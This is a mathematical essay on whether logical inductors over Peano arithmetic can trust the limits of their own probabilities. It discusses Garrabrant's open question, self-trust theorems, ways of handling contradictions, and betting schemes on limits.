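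The logical inductor with Garrabrant's instruction can be accurate about its current probabilities while remaining uncertain about its limiting ones. For large n, it assigns a probability close to 1 on day n to the sentence Pₙ(⊤) > 0.99, as the introspection theorem requires. The 2013 principle would also require it to assign limiting probability 1 to the sentence P∞(⊤) > 0.99. That sentence is true, but the inductor can't give it a higher limiting probability than Con(PA).

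## Can the process trust the limit of its own beliefs?

Nobody knows whether a logical inductor can trust its limit while PA proves that the limit exists. Garrabrant posed the problem in September 2016. Is there a logical inductor over PA such that, for every sentence φ,

- PA proves that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and
- E_n(P∞(φ)) and P_n(φ) draw together as n grows?

The limit P∞(φ) may be irrational, but its expected value is an average of the probabilities of sentences of the form "P∞(φ) > i/n", each of which only compares the limit with a fraction.

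For a fixed φ, the second requirement comes down to a single equation. P_n(φ) tends to P∞(φ) by definition. The expected value also converges, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove for every quantity that the theory pins down. Its limit is the average of the values that the completions of PA give the quantity, weighted by P∞. Trust in the limit therefore means that

the average of P∞(φ) over the completions of PA = P∞(φ)

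Some completions contain false statements about the program, for instance that P∞(φ) is 0.2 when it is really 0.7. The process trusts its limit if these errors cancel out.

### Trusting a later day

Logical inductors do trust the probabilities they will assign on any later day that a program can compute. The theorems use a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n). Some program must compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that traders can tell when day f(n) has arrived. For any computable function, some deferral function grows faster, because f(n) can be late enough to leave time for computing it.

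Suppose an efficient program outputs a sentence φₙ each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P_n(φₙ) and E_n(P_f(n)(φₙ)) draw together as n grows

So the process doesn't keep expecting its probabilities to rise or fall. If it gives a sentence probability 0.5, it may treat 0.2 and 0.8 as equally likely values on day f(n), but it can't treat 0.8 as likely and 0.2 as unlikely.

A simplified trade shows why. Suppose the price of φ is 60 cents today, and the process expects it to be 70 cents on day f(n). A trader buys one share of φ for 60 cents and sells, for 70 cents, a promise to pay whatever φ costs on day f(n). The promise consists of n small bets, one on each sentence "P_f(n)(φ) > i/n", so rounding can cost the trader up to 1/n of a dollar. On day f(n) the trader sells its share, uses the proceeds to cover the promise, whatever the price is, and keeps the 10 cents, less any rounding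 loss. PA eventually proves what the price was, which closes the bets, and the trader can start again. If the forecast were below today's price, the opposite trade would make money.

The self-trust theorem is stronger. It concerns what the process believes about φₙ in the cases where its later probability for φₙ will be above some threshold p. Let w be a weight that is 0 when P_f(n)(φₙ) is at or below p, rises continuously just above p, and is 1 from there on. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

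E_n(1(φₙ) × w) ≥ p × E_n(w) − (an error that tends to 0)

Roughly, the probability of φₙ today, given that its probability will later be above p, is at least p. For example, a process that now gives a sentence probability 0.2 will still give it at least about 0.95 conditional on its later probability being above 0.95.

The weight has to change gradually because of paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be true exactly when P_f(n)(φₙ) is below 0.5. If the later probability is 0.5 or more, then φₙ is false, so the process's current probability for φₙ, conditional on that, should be near 0. With a sharp cut-off at 0.5, the theorem would require this conditional probability to be at least about 0.5. With a gradual weight, the process can defer to its later beliefs in general and still predict that they will be wrong about sentences like φₙ.

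### No day settles a bet on the limit

If we replace the price on day f(n) with the limiting price, the trade no longer works. The trader buys φ for 60 cents and receives 70 cents for a promise to pay P∞(φ) dollars. Suppose it later sells φ for 65 cents, after the price seems to have settled. It then has 75 cents, but the amount it owes depends on the prices on all later days. If PA never proves an upper bound on P∞(φ), there may always be plausible worlds in which P∞(φ) is 1 and the trader has lost 25 cents. Each repetition of the trade adds another possible loss, so the trader's net worth is not bounded below and its profits don't count as exploitation.

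Choosing a very late day f(n) doesn't help, because no computable function gives a day by which every sentence's price has settled. This is why Mercier and colleagues find limit-computable probabilities so unhelpful. Even if the price has settled, the bet stays open until PA proves it.

### Setting every price to 0

With Garrabrant's instruction to set all probabilities to 0 after a contradiction, the process fails the test of trust on ⊤. The expected value of P∞(⊤) tends to P∞(Con(PA)), while P_n(⊤) tends to 1. If P∞(Con(PA)) is 0.9, the gap tends to 0.1.

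No other constant works. Setting every probability to 1 after a contradiction would give ⊤ the right expected limit, but would give a refutable sentence such as 0=1 an expected limit of 0.1 instead of 0. Setting every probability to 1/2 would give expected limits of 0.95 for ⊤ and 0.05 for 0=1.

### Switching to a replacement theory

The commenter on Garrabrant's post who proposed switching to a replacement theory after a contradiction hoped that this would secure trust as well as convergence. The argument starts with a sentence φ and a small tolerance ε. Since the process can estimate its current probability P_n(φ) almost exactly, it is enough to show that the expected distance between P_n(φ) and the limit P∞(φ) tends to 0. The distance is never more than 1, so this follows if the process eventually assigns probability close to 1 to the distance being below ε.

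To show this, the commenter reasoned that since PA proves convergence, there must be a finite set of exceptional days such that, for every other day n, PA proves

|P_n(φ) − P∞(φ)| < ε

These sentences would then form a list in which all but finitely many are theorems, so their probabilities would tend to 1 by provability induction.

The commenter later marked this paragraph as false. PA proves that there is some day N after which the distance is always below ε. Suppose that N = 1,000 in fact works. Then the displayed sentence is true for every day after day 1,000. But PA may not be able to prove it for any of those days, because each instance is a claim about all later prices, and proving it might require ruling out that the program will one day find a contradiction and switch. In a completion that contains ¬Con(PA), N can be a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary day, and then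 the sentence may fail for every ordinary day.

The commenter mentioned having a modified proof that works for PA + ¬Con(PA), but took it as a sign that the construction is broken.

### How the replacement theory can bias the expected limit

An example, derived here and not published, shows that the construction can fail, and not just its proof. It needs three choices, none of which affects whether the process is a logical inductor over PA:

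- When the program switches, ¬Con(PA) is the first sentence it tries to add.
- The program also switches if its list ever implies Con(PA), again going back to the previous day's list. By the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove, this happens only if PA is inconsistent. It ensures that ¬Con(PA) can still be added at the switch.
- The extra trader described earlier steers the price of Con(PA) to 0.90, and stops if the list ever settles Con(PA).

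PA can then prove what the limit of Con(PA) is in each of three cases. If PA is inconsistent, the program switches and adds ¬Con(PA), so the limit is 0. If PA is consistent but refutes Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) appears on the list as a theorem, so the limit is again 0. If PA is consistent and doesn't refute Con(PA), the limit is 0.9.

In reality, PA is consistent and doesn't refute Con(PA), so the limit is 0.9. But the process can't be sure of this. Since P∞(Con(PA)) is 0.9, it gives probability 0.1 to PA being inconsistent. It also gives some probability to PA being consistent while refuting Con(PA), because PA can't rule that out. Suppose this probability is 0.05, which leaves 0.85 for the case that really holds. The expected limit is then

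0.85 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.765

This is 0.135 below the actual limit.

The example also shows why the withdrawn step fails. On every late enough day, the price of Con(PA) is within 0.01 of its limit. PA can't prove this for even one such day, because PA could then prove that the limit is not 0, and hence that PA is consistent.

A different replacement theory would reduce the bias but not remove it. At best, the limit of Con(PA) would be 1 whenever PA is inconsistent, which would raise the expected limit to 0.865. So with these probabilities, no rule for handling a contradiction can make this process trust its limit. That includes the filter Garrabrant suggested as a starting point, which skips any theorem that contradicts earlier ones.

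This doesn't settle Garrabrant's question, because the process in the example steers the probability of Con(PA) to the same value whenever it can. In another process, the limit might vary more across completions, and the errors might cancel. But other completions would still have to overestimate the limit to balance those in which PA is consistent and refutes Con(PA).

### Freezing the prices

The same commenter had first tried freezing all prices at their last values when a contradiction is found. If the program always gives tautologies price 1, which it can do by using truth tables, then the frozen price of ⊤ is also 1, and this avoids Garrabrant's counterexample.

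The self-trust theorem does not cover freezing, even though logical inductors trust their prices on later days and, if PA is inconsistent, the limit is just the price on some later day. The theorem requires a deferral function, which must be computable, and no computable function gives the day of the freeze. As n grows, the process becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will appear by day f(n), for any computable f. Conditional on PA being inconsistent, it therefore expects the freeze to come later than any day the theorem can reach. A trader who planned to close a bet on the day of the freeze would never close it, because PA is consistent.

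The commenter couldn't prove this but thought something along these lines might work. The steered process is a counterexample to the general claim. Whatever probability Con(PA) has at the freeze, its expected limit is at most 0.865, when it should be 0.9.

### Does it help to assume consistency?

While working on this approach, the commenter noticed that assuming Con(PA) doesn't seem to change what the process expects of its own later prices. The claim is that for every deferral function f,

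E_n(P_f(n)(φ) | Con(PA)) and P_n(φ) draw together as n grows

Con(PA) is true, so conditioning on it should only improve the forecast. But if conditioning on it could improve the forecast, a trader could profit from the difference.

According to the proof in the comment, the expected price on day f(n), given Con(PA), is close to the expected limit, which is close to the expected price today. The justification is that PA + Con(PA) proves that the process is a logical inductor. Again, this isn't enough, because proving that prices converge doesn't show that they have nearly converged by any particular day. In the steered example, given Con(PA), the expected price of Con(PA) on day f(n) tends to 0.9, but the expected limit of that price is only 0.765/0.9 = 0.85.

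The claim itself is true for every fixed φ, and a direct proof avoids the limit. Suppose that P∞(φ) is 0.7. From some day on, all prices of φ are between 0.69 and 0.71, so the sentence

0.69 < P_f(n)(φ) < 0.71

is true for all but finitely many n. Here, each of the true sentences is also a theorem, because PA only has to run the program up to day f(n) and compare its output with two fractions. By provability induction, the process becomes nearly certain of them. Conditioning on Con(PA) yields a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA), which becomes nearly certain of them too. Both therefore expect a price near 0.7, and the same reasoning works for any other tolerance.

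Conditioning on ¬Con(PA) makes no difference either, since PA + ¬Con(PA) is also consistent. So in the long run, the process's uncertainty about Con(PA) doesn't affect its forecasts for days that a program can name, but it can greatly affect its forecast of the limit. For example, with the instruction to set all prices to 0, the expected limit of ⊤ is 1 given Con(PA) and 0 given ¬Con(PA).

### An assignment that does trust itself

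A process can trust the limit of its own beliefs if it doesn't have to be a logical inductor. In *A limit computable self reflective distribution*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat construct a limit computable assignment P that is coherent with a theory T. P also satisfies Christiano's principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. The original result added a new symbol for P, and T had no axioms about that symbol. In this construction, statements about P instead use a formula that defines P in T's own language.

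Such an assignment assigns probability 1 to P(φ) lying in any interval around its actual value, however narrow, so its expected value for P(φ) is exactly P(φ). This is the equation required in Garrabrant's question.

T might prove facts about the formula that conflict with the principle. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat avoid this with a definition that starts by searching for a proof in T that P does not have some finite pattern of values. If the search finds one, P takes exactly those values. T would then also prove that P has them, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore never rules out any finite pattern. The second part of the definition can then give P values that satisfy the principle, which exist by Kakutani's theorem.

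The drawback is that T can prove almost nothing about P. It can't even prove that P(⊤) is above 1/2, because that would rule out a pattern in which P(⊤) is 0.3. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat consider this a weakness for their main intended use, in which an agent reasons about its own beliefs. A commenter on their post was less worried, arguing that as long as the assignment doesn't give probability 1 to falsehoods about itself, one can condition it on observations of its own values, and the theory doesn't need to prove them.

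The construction hides the assignment from the theory, whereas Garrabrant wants PA to prove something about every limit. It also doesn't cover the probabilities assigned before the limit, which make a logical inductor useful.

### The limit is not a logical inductor

The Alignment Forum contributor Diffractor shows in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a market that used the limiting prices from the first day on would not be a logical inductor, even though those prices might seem the best a market could have.

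The argument uses a tree of independent sentences. It starts with a Rosser sentence R for PA, so that both PA + R and PA + ¬R are consistent. Each of these two theories has its own Rosser sentence, and the tree continues in the same way. After m steps there are 2ᵐ conjunctions. PA refutes none of them, but exactly one is true. Their limiting prices add up to 1, so at least one has a limiting price of at most 1/2ᵐ, which is less than a millionth of a dollar after 20 steps.

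A trader goes through all the conjunctions, one a day. Each day it sells what it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next conjunction. Because the prices never change, it gets its dollar back every time and never has more than $1 at risk. On the day it buys the cheap conjunction from the twentieth step, it holds over a million shares, and in some plausible world each is worth $1. As it works through later steps, its plausible net worth has no upper bound, so it exploits the market. In an ordinary logical inductor, the price can fall overnight, so the trader might lose part of its dollar again and again, with no limit on its total losses.

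Diffractor took this as a hint that the logical induction criterion is too strong, because it counts gains like this trader's as exploitation. In any one world, this trader's net worth is −$1 on most days, with occasional spikes. One could instead count a trader as exploiting the market only if its net worth in some world tends to infinity, but a reply to the post sketches another trader that exploits constant prices even under that definition.

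The result makes trust in the limit harder to justify. A process can defer to its prices on day f(n) because they belong to the same unexploitable market, but the limiting prices, taken as a market of their own, aren't protected from exploitation. The result also counts against freezing the market. If PA is inconsistent, a frozen market has constant prices from then on, so it can't be a logical inductor over a replacement theory.

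### Could a bet on the limit ever pay?

Trading can't enforce trust in the limit because PA may never settle bets on it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose another way to settle bets on sentences with several quantifiers, such as "P∞(φ) > 0.7". This sentence means that, for some day N and some margin 1/k, the price of φ is at least 0.7 + 1/k on every day after N.

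Checking the quantifiers up to a growing bound doesn't work. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example is the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. This is false, but it is true among the numbers up to any bound, because the bound is the largest of them. Similarly, if the price is above 0.7 today, there is a day N such that the price has been above 0.7 from day N until today.

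They instead use a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Someone who holds a share in "there is an x such that A(x)" may choose a finite set of numbers and exchange the share for one in "A(x) holds for one of these numbers". For a share in "A(x) holds for every x", the opponent chooses the finite set, and the holder must accept a share in "A(x) holds for all of these numbers". In a bet on P∞(φ) > 0.7, the buyer might choose day 1,000 and a margin of 0.01, and the seller might reply with days 5,000 and 80,000. A program then computes the prices on those two days, and the buyer wins $1 if both are at least 0.71.

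No formal theory has special status in this market. A trader who relies on PA's theorems gains influence only by winning games, so traders can bet on the limit without a proof from PA.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that the prices in their market converge. They also claim that a sentence's price tends to 1 if some program playing as the buyer can beat every program playing as the seller, and to 0 if some seller program can beat every buyer program. But this second claim is false. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is true exactly when its own price in this market eventually stays below 1/2. If D is true, the buyer can win by naming a day after which the price stays below 1/2, so the claim implies that the price tends to 1, which is a contradiction. If D is false, the price is at least 1/2 on infinitely many days. The seller can then win by searching for such a day after the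 one the buyer names, so the claim implies that the price tends to 0, which is also a contradiction.

The proof assumes that a trader with a winning strategy gets paid. But the rules let players pass indefinitely, so a seller who is bound to lose never has to move, and the buyer's money stays tied up.

A deadline for each move would ensure that the bets pay out, but they would no longer be about the limit. A buyer who named day 1,000 would win if the seller failed to find a bad day before the deadline, even if the price collapsed later. If a computable function sets the deadline, the bet only concerns days that a program can compute, and the process already trusts its prices on those days.

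### The question remains open

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an answer to Garrabrant's question. The post has only the two comments discussed here, both from the same reader.

Another question in the post is whether trust in the limit would imply a self-trust property for P∞, or whether some simple addition to the definition of a logical inductor would imply every property we could want its beliefs about P∞ to have. The equation alone doesn't imply self-trust, because it constrains only the expected limit. Suppose a process gives φ probability 1/2 and believes that the limit will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected limit is 1/2, as the equation requires. But given that the limit will be high, it is certain that φ is false, which is the opposite of self-trust. It is unknown whether a logical inductor could have such beliefs about its limit.
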